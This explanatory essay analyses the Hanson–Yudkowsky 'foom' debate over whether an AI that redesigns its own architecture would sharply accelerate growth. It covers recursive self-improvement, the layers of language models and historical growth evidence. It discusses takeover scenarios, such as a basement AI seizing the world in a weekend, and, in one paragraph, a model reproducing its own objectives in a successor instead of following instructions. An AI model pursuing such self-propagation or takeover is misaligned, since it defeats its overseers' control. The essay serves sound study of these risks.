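# Would an AI's Ability to Redesign Its Own Mind Be a Decisive New Cause of Growth?

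## The question and where it comes from

"Foom" means a very fast, very large rise in one AI's capability through self-improvement. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began arguing in 2008 about how likely foom is. Much of their disagreement is about the effect of one ability that humans mostly lack, the ability to redesign one's own mind architecture. A mind's architecture is the basic design by which it learns and thinks, as distinct from what it knows and the machine it runs on. Yudkowsky expects an AI with this ability to progress much faster than the past pace, while Hanson expects the ability to be one more of the many things that have helped growth.

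### The dispute as Hanson put it in 2013

Hanson gives the sharpest statement of the claim in *Foom Debate, Again*, a blog post of February 2013. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky holds that changing its own architecture gives an AI an enormous advantage. In this view, a cheap and unnoticed AI of low initial ability, a "small project machine in a basement", could well become able to take over the world without warning in a short time, such as a weekend.

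The wording is Hanson's, and he has given different timespans elsewhere (a few days in 2008, a few weeks in 2011), but Yudkowsky's own picture is similar. In a live debate in 2011, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky described a programming team that adds some deep insights of its own to other researchers' published work. The team works in a basement for a while and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and the explosion starts there.

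Hanson agrees that AIs that intentionally change their mind designs would be a new growth factor, and that this ability could help them improve themselves. A growth factor here is anything that raises the capacity of an economy, a species or an AI system, such as population, writing, trade or better algorithms. But he doubts that a new factor would lead to "foom". Many dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth rates have jumped and stayed up only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. So one more factor probably won't cause another such jump, unless there is some reason to think this one is unusually likely to.

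Hanson calls the historical record a "useful if weak" guide and does not claim that it rules out a foom. Showing that self-redesign belongs to a rare and powerful kind of factor would answer him, and Yudkowsky thinks he can show this.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what would count as showing this. The previous June, Yudkowsky had complained that arguments by analogy degenerate into "reference class tennis", in which everyone has a favourite comparison, Hanson's being the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson replied that he has no one true analogy. He wants categories that a community of researchers has already tried out on real problems, and he thinks economists have the best ones for growth in broad capability. New concepts that haven't been tested this way seem to him a poor foundation, at least until someone observes an AI growing substantially by its own efforts.

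### From Good's machine to the foom debate

The underlying idea is older than either man's version of it. The statistician Irving John Good set it out in a paper that later writers date to 1965 or 1966, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument is short:

- Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
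- Designing machines is one of those activities.
- So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
- There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against that forecast but not against his argument about what would follow if someone built one.

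The last step of the argument is weakly supported. If a machine can design a better machine, there is a feedback loop, a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. But the loop's existence doesn't determine how much each turn adds. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent better, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent, and so on forever. The machine then ends up only about 21 percent better than it was at the start. If every turn adds 10 percent and takes equally long, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate. For the growth rate to rise, the turns have to add larger percentages or take less time, and nothing in Good's four steps guarantees either.

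In Good's argument, a machine builds another machine. When Yudkowsky retold the argument in 2011, he added a variant in which the AI reprograms parts of itself. He thought an AI rewriting its own source code would probably be the purest and fastest form of the intelligence explosion. The term "recursive self-improvement" covers both versions, because in each, AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones carry out the next round.

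Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the idea at length on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, between June and December 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. In November, when Yudkowsky had not responded to a request to set out his case, Hanson summarized it for him. In Hanson's summary, a machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself gets faster at it as it gets smarter, and faster still the more of its own parts it can usefully change. Whoever has the higher growth rate eventually overtakes any rival, however large the rival's head start.

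Yudkowsky replied with a different version. He proposed fitting reasonable curves to the history of how well evolution and then humans have produced good designs, then applying the same curves to an AI that puts much of its flow of ideas back into its own efficiency. He wrote that the result is either flat, if the AI is below some threshold, or foom, if it is above. So in his view, the ability to edit its own code would not be enough to make an AI take off. Hanson responded that the story seemed to depend on which innovations raise growth rates, a question economists had studied closely.

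The live debate took place at the trading firm Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011. Its motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry did. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, with twenty fewer people voting, it favoured Hanson's by 33 to 32. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

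Hanson wrote that the key issue in the debate is how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If a few large ones remain, a team might find one and build it into an AI that then finds the next one sooner than all rival teams put together. If the remaining insights are mostly small, no team gets that far ahead. Hanson expected small ones, and thought that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power. MIRI published the blog posts and the transcript as a book in 2013.

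The question has since become practical, because AI companies report that their models do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's own AI research (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). METR, an independent research organisation that Anthropic let examine its internal data, concluded in November 2026 that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up in the company's progress, with human researchers still in control (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, 2026).

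### Growth rates, and why a large improvement can leave them alone

A growth rate is the proportion by which something rises per unit of time. If capability $A$ grows at a constant rate $g$, then

$$A(t) = A_0 e^{gt}$$

and the doubling time, which is how long $A$ takes to double, is $\ln 2 / g$. Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at about fifteen years, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to him. That works out at roughly 4.7 percent a year. He adds that doubling times have stayed fairly steady because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy. He calls a long period of roughly constant growth like this a growth mode.

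Steady growth requires a great deal of invention. Each invention raises the level of capability a little, and a continuing stream of them keeps the growth rate where it is. It therefore matters whether a factor has a level effect, which raises capability once, or a rate effect, which makes capability grow faster from then on.

Take algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of capability. Suppose, as a round number, that it triples every year. Someone then finds a new design that doubles it, once. On the existing trend a doubling takes

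$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} \approx 0.63 \text{ years}$$

or about seven and a half months. So the design is worth seven and a half months of ordinary progress. Its owner stands today where the trend would have arrived in seven and a half months, and over the next year efficiency triples, exactly as it would have done anyway.

Compare this with a discovery that gives no immediate gain but doubles the growth rate, so that efficiency rises ninefold a year instead of threefold. Both discoveries arrive at the end of year 1:

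| End of year | Trend alone | Efficiency doubles once | Growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 243 |
| 4 | 81 | 162 | 2,187 |

The one-off doubling stays permanently at twice the trend, while the rate effect starts with no lead and is 27 times ahead after three years.

Real cases are harder to interpret than this. A discovery that modestly raised the growth rate, say from tripling each year to multiplying by 3.3, would take a little over seven years to catch up with the single doubling. Until then, the doubling would look like the more important discovery, even though it matters less. Also, a trend of tripling every year contains about 1.6 doublings a year. If those doublings come from new designs of this sort, the latest one is already part of the trend and doesn't put anyone ahead of it.

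Hanson applied the same distinction to the large historical cases. He wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that whatever first set humans apart raised the growth rate of the population they could support, without immediately raising its size. He thinks the same of farming and industry. To be a comparable cause, self-redesign would also have to raise the rate of growth. Yudkowsky argues that it would, because the AI would be improving the thing that makes its next improvement, so a gain in level would also bring a gain in speed. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how much faster the better AI can search for its next improvement, compared with how much harder that improvement is to find.

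### What "decisive" could mean

To call self-redesign a decisive new cause of growth is to make at least four claims, and one can accept some of them and reject others:

1. It raises the growth rate, instead of lifting capability once.
2. It does so suddenly.
3. It keeps the growth rate high.
4. It does all this without help from other factors, such as more computing power, more data or more researchers.

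A factor could raise the growth rate slowly. Hanson objected in 2008 that an AI able to change its own design might still lack the wisdom to change it usefully, and if that wisdom takes decades to build up, so does the effect. "Suddenly" is also ambiguous without a timescale. In the passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson says the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months. That is sudden compared with a doubling time of fifteen years, but a decade is well over a thousand times as long as a weekend, so two people who agree that the change will be sudden may be imagining quite different events.

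A sudden rise may not last, either. In the post that opens the 2013 book, Hanson describes sets of tools that are good at improving one another and so improve very fast. He says these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. Growth would then return to its old rate, but the level effect would remain and could be very large.

The fourth claim is the hardest to check, because AI designs have been improving while computing power and research staff have also been growing. A clean test would hold staff and computing power fixed and check whether progress still speeds up. The basement story depends on this claim, since a project in a basement has little else to draw on. Someone who thinks self-redesign will speed up progress enormously, but only if the supply of chips also keeps growing, rejects this claim but accepts the other three.

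The fifth claim, that a single project takes over the world, does not follow from the other four. Every leading developer might gain the same ability within the same few months, and growth could then accelerate everywhere with no one far ahead. In 2011, Hanson gave the example of emulations of human brains that run twenty times faster than the originals, but that no team can run much more cheaply than its rivals. The economy would grow faster, but there would be no local winner. He made a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, in which Edinburgh gained some advantage by starting early but did not come to rule other places. He also said that growth could become very fast on a world scale, and that the issue was how local it would be. Yudkowsky's technical report at the end of the 2013 book also discusses local and distributed explosions under a separate heading.

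A takeover also doesn't strictly need the four growth claims. Hanson allowed that a single powerful enough insight might carry an AI all the way in one step, which would be a very large level effect. People do conflate the two questions. Econlib (2013), announcing the free book, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner", thereby rejecting both a sudden arrival and a takeover. The Jane Street motion was only about first movers' share of the new world, so an audience member could have voted against Yudkowsky while believing all four growth claims.

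## What counts as redesigning a mind's architecture

Yudkowsky pictured self-redesign as a program rewriting its own code. But today's AI systems have several layers, and only some of them are code. Depending on the layer, a change may take minutes or years. So when someone says that an AI has redesigned itself, it matters which layer it changed.

### The layers of a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs text through the network, measures how badly the network predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Developers then build a scaffold around the trained network, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Someone who wants a better system can work on any of six things:

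| Layer | What a change involves | What it costs | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Designing faster chips, or buying more of them | Years for a new chip, large sums for more chips | The existing model runs faster; later models can also be larger |
| Network design | Changing the size of the network or how its parts pass information | Little to write down, but usually a full training run to get the benefit | Usually only a successor, because the old weights fit the old design |
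| Learning algorithm | Changing the rule that turns errors into new weights | The same | A successor, or the existing model if its training continues |
| Training data | Gathering, filtering or generating examples | Anything from cheap to very expensive, plus the training | A successor, or the existing model after further training |
| Learned weights | Training the model further on chosen examples ("fine-tuning"), or editing the numbers directly | Usually far less than a full training run | An altered copy of the existing model |
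| Scaffold | Rewriting instructions, memory or tools | Often minutes or hours of writing and testing | The existing model, as soon as the new version starts |

Machine-learning researchers usually use "architecture" to mean only the network design. In the foom debate, the word also covers the learning algorithm, but not hardware or training data. It is less clear whether it covers the weights and the scaffold.

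The two layers that most clearly count as architecture are the hardest for a running model to change in itself, because the benefit usually comes only with the next training run. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists feedback loops at most of these layers, from AI that develops tools for making faster chips to AI that modifies its own scaffold. He points out that none is instantaneous and that many could take months or years per cycle.

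Researchers disagree about which part of a self-modifying system is the most fundamental. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, rank these systems by whether they change their prompts, memory, weights or scaffold code, and treat scaffold code as the most fundamental. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) first separates changes to the model from changes to the scaffold, which includes prompts, memory and tools. The survey's distinction is more useful here because a system can rewrite its entire scaffold without changing its network.

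### Yudkowsky's ladder of levels

Yudkowsky had his own scheme, which he set out in "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of December 2008 that forms chapter 33 of the debate book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. It has five levels, running from the process that built a mind down to the particular problem the mind is solving. He called the boundaries "semi-arbitrary". The right-hand column below extends his scheme to language models, which he did not discuss:

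| Level | In a human | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | Engineers and the training process |
| Cognitive: the algorithms that do the thinking | Neural circuitry | Mostly the weights |
| Metaknowledge: knowing how to find things out | Science, mathematics | The weights, plus instructions in the scaffold |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | The weights, plus documents the scaffold fetches |
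| Object level: the problem at hand | Building a bridge | The user's task |

Yudkowsky thought people badly underrate the cognitive level because they can't observe it in themselves. For example, people know what they are seeing without knowing how their visual cortex works.

Yudkowsky illustrates self-redesign with two tasks for a sophisticated AI. Writing a chess program is an object-level problem, and solving it leaves the AI's own mind the same. Finding a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories looks like another object-level problem, but if X is the algorithm the AI itself uses, the AI can install the answer in itself. Its problem-solving, the bottom level, has then also become the top level, the process that builds its mind. Yudkowsky's argument that self-redesign differs in kind from earlier growth factors rests on this step.

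He also made a narrower point about definitions, in reply to people who said that self-improvement was nothing new because humanity was already doing it. He said that inventing agriculture and using it to support more inventors is different from "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM" (a computer's working memory), and that people have to accept this distinction before they can argue about whether the effects would be similar. This seems right, but Hanson could accept the distinction and still say that the effects would be similar.

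### Where the two schemes fail to match

Hardware and training data are not on the ladder. This is mostly a matter of classification, because Yudkowsky counted computing power, sensory bandwidth and the number of trials as "optimization resources", separate from the quality of a mind's design.

The weights are harder to classify. Yudkowsky granted that the line between procedures and facts in an AI is blurred in theory, but he thought one could often distinguish algorithms from content in practice. With a language model, one mostly can't. The human-written code is short compared with the network, and it specifies how to combine and adjust the weights. The weights contain both whatever procedure the model follows to add two numbers and the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Nobody wrote either of these, and together they span three levels of the ladder.

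In the memory example, a language model that reads its own source code in search of algorithm X will not find a passage it can swap for something better. It could write itself a searchable notebook in the scaffold, a shallow change that might work the same day but would leave the network as it was. It could train itself further on recall exercises. Or it could design a network that handles longer texts at once and train a successor with that design, which would be a deep change but a slow one. Yudkowsky's example requires a change as quick as the notebook and as deep as the new network.

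Some supporters of Yudkowsky's approach saw part of this problem. The LessWrong entry *recursive self improvement* describes "seed AIs", which are designed specifically to improve themselves. It adds that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because they weren't built to do so. If the entry is right, today's leading systems, which are neural networks, fit the 2008 picture less well than the systems Yudkowsky had in mind.

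Zhang and colleagues state the difficulty more formally. They argue that complete self-modification requires a system to be able to recover and alter an adequate description of its own relevant structure. For a language model without a scaffold, this would include its weights and the mechanisms that run them, though the description need not copy out every number. They find no evidence that current models have this degree of access to themselves, but they present this as a judgement about today's designs and do not claim that their theorems alone imply it.

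Human engineers have no such description of the models either, yet they have improved them for years by changing the design or the data, retraining, and measuring the result. An AI could do the same for a successor without understanding its own weights. Its poor understanding of itself is therefore a serious obstacle to making informed edits to its own mind, but a much smaller obstacle to improvement by trial and error.

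### Architecture against content

Hanson doubted that architecture was what mattered most, a view he took partly from Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until the system knew enough to read and ask questions on its own. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that adjusting architecture, implementation and representation brings only limited progress, and that "someone has to bite the Content bullet". The Cyc team changed its code only when new knowledge would not fit.

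In "I Heart Cyc", chapter 31 of the debate book, Hanson used this point against Yudkowsky. He argued that if learning speed depends mostly on what a mind already knows, even a brilliant new architecture will learn slowly at first because it starts out nearly empty, which makes architecture-based fooms less plausible. He added that anyone who admires Eurisko should take its creator's conclusion seriously.

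Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc might keep some ability to handle the number four and little else. Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, because replacing every word you speak or hear with a random symbol would ruin your ability to converse. Yudkowsky responded that you can train a chimp to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimp's cognitive architecture is far more sophisticated than Cyc's. Hanson replied that computers already do many things no one can train a chimp to do, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good place to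 start.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc itself. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if content mattered as much as Lenat thought, but the developers of language models didn't. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have "sought the wrong content or format". The broader claim that content matters so much has held up better. Language models get most of what they know from an enormous amount of human writing, and even a network of the best current design can do nothing useful until it is trained. But the writing already existed, and learning from it took a suitable network and learning algorithm, run on enough hardware. The success of language models therefore doesn't settle the dispute in either man's favour.

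The comparison with chimpanzees has the same difficulty. Hanson argued in 2011 that the key human advantage was culture, the accumulation of insights across generations, and that no large architectural advantage is needed to explain it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain. But he also thinks culture gives only minor benefits until its support reaches a threshold. If so, modest changes in the brain's design made the later growth of culture possible, and someone on Yudkowsky's side could accept Hanson's whole account and still call those changes decisive.

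Hanson's other argument is that minds, like cities, improve best by gradual steps. In "Is the City-ularity Near?", chapter 32 of the book, he notes that the land around New York City was worth some $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organised themselves on it, and that nobody understands that organisation at a deep level. He doesn't worry that some very clever people will find a theory of cities, build a perfect one, and use the profits to conquer the world, because he thinks cities work well by getting lots of details right. He says minds are also full of parts that depend on one another in intricate ways.

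The analogy applies well to editing a trained network by hand, where a change in one place may upset many others. It applies less well to retraining, which builds all the interdependent parts afresh to suit the new design. Developers can also try a design on a small network before they pay for a large one. City planners can't do either. Hanson anticipated some of this when he granted that change might cost less in a city built from scratch, provided the builders knew which changes were good ideas. Small trials are one way for developers to find that out. The two of them disagree about whether a powerful theory of minds exists, and the analogy can't show that none does.

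### Hard cases

A change can reasonably be counted as redesigning a mind's architecture if it alters how the system learns or thinks across a wide range of tasks. This is a matter of degree, and some cases are hard to classify.

Learning algebra doesn't redesign the mind's architecture, because the way the brain learns stays the same and algebra belongs with knowledge or metaknowledge on Yudkowsky's ladder. This is true even though algebra is a general tool and learning it physically alters connections in the brain.

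The same standard applies to a model that fine-tunes its own weights. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a system called SEAL, in which the model generates the material used to update its parameters. If that material is a set of algebra exercises, the model has done roughly what the student did, and the change in its weights isn't enough to count as a redesign. Training that taught the model to check its reasoning on every subject would come much closer, even though the network design and the learning algorithm would stay the same.

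An agent that rewrites its scaffold is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as its mind. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) defines "recursive self-design" broadly enough to include it. The system must be open to inspection and modification, and later rounds must be able to start from the versions it keeps, but it doesn't have to rewrite its weights. A scaffold qualifies if it materially changes how the underlying model works in use. This definition is reasonable if the mind is the model and scaffold together, because an agent that adds a second pass to look for mistakes thinks differently on every task.

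There may be a ceiling, though, on how far a system can improve by rewriting only its scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that for any fixed set of weights $W$ there is a best quality $V^*(W)$ that any scaffold within the model's reach could achieve. Once rewriting stops opening up new kinds of scaffold, progress levels off at or below $V^*(W)$. To keep improving without limit, the system has to raise $V^*(W)$ by changing the weights or the network design, and its tests have to develop along with it. The assumption of a ceiling is plausible, but nobody knows how high the ceiling is for a given model. Some systems already change both their weights and their scaffold. *SIA* (2026) presents one and contrasts it with Hyperagents, which edits only the scaffold.

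An emulation is a scanned human brain running as software. Running it faster is a hardware change, and running more copies is a larger population. But altering the rule by which its simulated neurons strengthen their connections would change the learning algorithm of a running mind. That is about as close as any case comes to what Yudkowsky described. He wrote in 2008 that the first explosion couldn't happen through human brains, because no one could modify them until AI was already superintelligent. Emulation would remove the physical obstacle, but editors still wouldn't understand what they were changing, since an emulated brain is also a mass of connections that nobody designed. They also couldn't retrain it from scratch without losing the person, so Hanson's point about cities applies fully here.

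The remaining case is an AI that designs a different AI. An AI that invents and trains a new kind of network has redesigned an architecture in the fullest sense, but not its own architecture.

### Whether the "self" matters

Ord counts both self-editing and building an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement, even when humans still do almost all of the work. This seems the right choice for the question of growth, because a given gain in capability helps the next round equally whether the improved system is an edited copy or a new machine.

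The growth argument requires the improved system to do the next round of improving, and a change of architecture doesn't guarantee that. In neural architecture search, a program automatically tries out many network designs and keeps the best. This redesigns networks, but the search program is no better at searching afterwards. In a classification by Roman Yampolskiy that Zhang and colleagues adopt, this counts as "weak" self-improvement, which leads to diminishing returns. "Strong" self-improvement raises the ability to improve, and Zhang and colleagues think no deployed system has convincingly achieved it. Conversely, an agent can change how it improves itself without changing any of its weights, by rewriting the instructions it follows when it rewrites itself.

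Even a closed loop may do nothing useful. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) borrows a distinction from Duan and colleagues between structural and effective recursion. In structural recursion, a revision is passed down and controls a later round of improvement. In effective recursion, the revision also yields better successors on a comparable budget, as judged independently. Structural recursion can be established by reading the code, but establishing effective recursion takes an experiment.

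The self does matter for some other questions, such as whether the successor does what people asked for. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that a successor shares the older model's lineage and may inherit its objectives. A model that regards the successor as another self might therefore have a reason to reproduce itself in the successor instead of following instructions. This matters more for who controls the process than for how fast it goes.

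The way an AI redesigns itself also affects what outside resources it needs. An AI that could edit its own mind deeply and directly might get by on the computer it already has, as the AI in Yudkowsky's basement scenario was supposed to. An AI that has to train a successor to get a new architecture needs enough chips for the training run and the smaller trial runs before it, and has to wait for them to finish. Deep changes to neural networks mostly involve training a successor, which makes the basement scenario harder to believe than one in which a large company's AI designs the next one.

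## The argument that this factor is different in kind

If deep changes to a neural network mean training a successor, self-redesign will be slower than Yudkowsky pictured. That doesn't answer his main argument, which is that self-redesign is a different kind of cause from anything earlier in history. He made the case in blog posts in 2008 and more carefully in a technical report in 2013. In his terms, it runs as follows:

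1. The history of life and technology is a history of optimisation processes, first natural selection and then human thought.
2. A change to the process that does the optimising matters more than a change to its products.
3. Natural selection and human thought have both left their own core design almost unchanged. Yudkowsky calls this core a protected level.
4. An AI that could redesign itself all the way down would have no protected level doing the optimising.
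5. So past growth curves, which all come from periods with a protected level in place, are a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve.

### History as optimisation

Yudkowsky uses "optimisation" to mean hitting a small target in a very large space of possibilities. He gives the example of a car in chapter 11 of his debate book with Hanson. If you rearrange its atoms at random, you will almost certainly not get anything that travels. A process that reliably produces cars is therefore a powerful optimiser.

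Human engineers can produce complex mechanisms much faster than natural selection can. Yudkowsky (2013) calculates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a mutation giving a 3 percent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

Hanson describes history in terms of population and resource use, which people can measure. He wrote that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his untested abstractions to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data.

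Yudkowsky replied that counting can miss improvements in design. Suppose a new kind of wolf burns 10 percent more energy a day and hunts 20 percent better. It may displace the old kind, but the supply of rabbits is limited, so the land then supports fewer wolves even though their design has improved.

He is right that population is an imperfect measure, but he has no general measure to replace it, and he acknowledged that discoveries are too dissimilar to measure on a common scale. His first premise is therefore more a way of describing history than a finding about it. The description could still be useful, but it can't support much of the argument on its own.

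### Changing the process or its products

When evolution produces a better amoeba, mutation, reproduction and selection carry on as before. Sex was an exception, because recombining the genes of two parents changed how natural selection works. Yudkowsky also counts cells and DNA as changes to the process, along with the human inventions of writing and science. He wrote that after such a change, history "enters a new epoch and everything proceeds faster from there".

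He thought that products could improve at an accelerating rate between these events, even while the process stayed the same, because one improvement often makes others possible. He compared this to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs".

Hanson set out to test this against history in a post of June 2008, *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*. "Meta-level" here refers to the process, as opposed to its products. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking the causes of growth in this order of importance:

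1. A new dominant process: natural selection, brains with culture, or a full artificial general intelligence.
2. An improvement to such a process: cells, sex, writing or science.
3. A product that opens the way to other products.

If this ranking is right, the largest accelerations should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture. Much smaller ones should coincide with the appearance of cells, sex, writing and science, and all others should be smaller still.

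Hanson looked first at the fossil record. One source he used lists five main events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion, single-celled organisms with a nucleus 1.8 billion, sexual organisms 1.1 billion, and animals 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five (cells and sex) improved the process, and none is a new process. He wrote that human culture "isn't remotely as noticeable" as these events. He acknowledged that the record is poor, and concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

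Hanson thought the evidence from human history was better. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have changed growth rates by similar amounts, but the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have changed them far more than the other two. The causes also look wrong. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Hanson found it more plausible that people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He said he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment on them.

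Readers objected to his use of fossils. One pointed out that North America's large animals disappeared at roughly the time humans arrived, so the effects of humans are very noticeable. Another said that the fossil record from before human culture shows no pottery or large hadron colliders, and that these were surely dramatic developments.

The readers have a point, and the timescale is also a problem. Hanson elsewhere dates the arrival of humans to about two million years ago, so animals have had some 300 times as long to leave a mark. And the start of natural selection can't appear as an acceleration in a record of living things, because nothing was alive before it. The fossil half of the test is therefore weak, but this doesn't affect what Hanson says about farming and industry.

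Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into him, and that farming hadn't crossed his mind as a major innovation. In his account, farming produced perhaps a hundred times as many people, worse fed than before. Their surplus crops then supported governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. Hanson puts these causes in the same order.

In later posts he added that changes to the process are rare, so most of the record will consist of products that led to other products, some of them enormous. Rarity doesn't show that changes to the process are weak. Evolution has no foresight, so a change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two.

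Hanson's response is hard to answer. If past accelerations had no particular connection with changes to the process, he asked, why worry that a future change to the process will cause one? If Yudkowsky keeps the strong claim that such changes cause the great accelerations, farming and industry count against it. He could instead make the weaker claim that such changes are one important kind of cause among several, which Hanson accepted. Hanson wrote that, "all else equal", they are probably stronger than other innovations.

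Yudkowsky chose the weaker claim. He said his thesis was about what happens when recursion is added, which nobody has observed. His case therefore depends much less on the historical ranking and much more on his claims about brains and feedback.

### What the brain's protection has cost

People invent sciences and technologies, but they do it with the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Yudkowsky believes that methods of thinking do change the brain, but only slightly. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, did not start thinking in accordance with it. No existing training in rationality can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein.

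Growth sped up with farming and again with industry, while the human brain stayed much the same. A fixed brain evidently doesn't prevent large accelerations, so perhaps the ability to redesign it would matter less than Yudkowsky thinks. He replies that people can't judge this by looking at other people, whose brains are all so similar. He says they have to look at chimpanzees, whose brains differ enough from ours that they can't be taught to test their ideas by experiment.

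He notes that the human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago and share about 95 percent of their DNA, and that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex. He says the difference in what the two species can build is vastly greater than these biological differences.

Yudkowsky dramatised the point in "Surprised by Brains", a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years but have never seen intelligence. Believer thinks the new "hominids" will soon design complex machines. Skeptic answers that chimpanzees share most of their brain design, so if hominids can trade ideas, chimpanzees will do it 95 percent as well. Believer suspects this is wrong but can't say exactly why.

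The dialogue shows that a sensible extrapolation can fail badly when a new kind of mind appears, but Yudkowsky wrote it knowing how things turned out, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen.

What can the comparison show about the returns to better brain design? Yudkowsky draws three conclusions, all of them limited:

- Improvements did not get drastically harder to find. It didn't take evolution ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
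- Better minds did not need exponentially more hardware. The whole path from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took much less than a hundredfold increase in brain size, even with millions of years of improved "algorithms" to run on it.
- Better design made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent. If more thinking brought little benefit, evolution would tend to pocket the saving and shrink the brain. Instead, brains grew over the course of hominid evolution, so more thinking must still have been worth the energy.

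The last argument is an instance of the Jevons paradox in economics, in which making something more efficient increases the total spent on it. When lighting gets cheaper, for example, people may buy so much more light that their bills go up.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably in the design of the brain, so the fourfold difference in size is weak evidence of what size alone would do. He also notes that his milestones are species distant enough to have their own names, which does not measure how well they could think. He adds that selection for intelligence may have strengthened over the period, so progress could have stayed steady even if improvements were getting harder.

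The comparison is also a single case, and it stops at the human level. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for improvement to suddenly become harder just beyond that point, and that human minds leave a lot of room for improvement. For example, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a reasonable argument that better designs exist, but we can't infer from it how much research it would take to find them.

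Hanson attributes the gap to the accumulation of culture, which raises another difficulty. If the decisive step was becoming able to build on other people's discoveries, that gain may be possible only once. An AI that learns from human writing already has this ability, so it would have no similar threshold left to cross.

Hanson also denied that the comparison is much evidence that one project would overtake the rest. Useful genetic changes can't easily cross from one species to another, so a key brain innovation in early humans could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread through imitation and talk, which has limited the lead of whoever had them first. Yudkowsky replied that a human can't install a ready-made, improved cortical algorithm. Hanson then asked why other AIs couldn't, which seems the right question for a world with several similar AIs.

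### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

To explain why an AI's progress might be uneven, Yudkowsky distinguished several ways in which one improvement can lead to more. He described three of them in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post of November 2008, and recursion in the next:

- In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farming led to repeated trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing.
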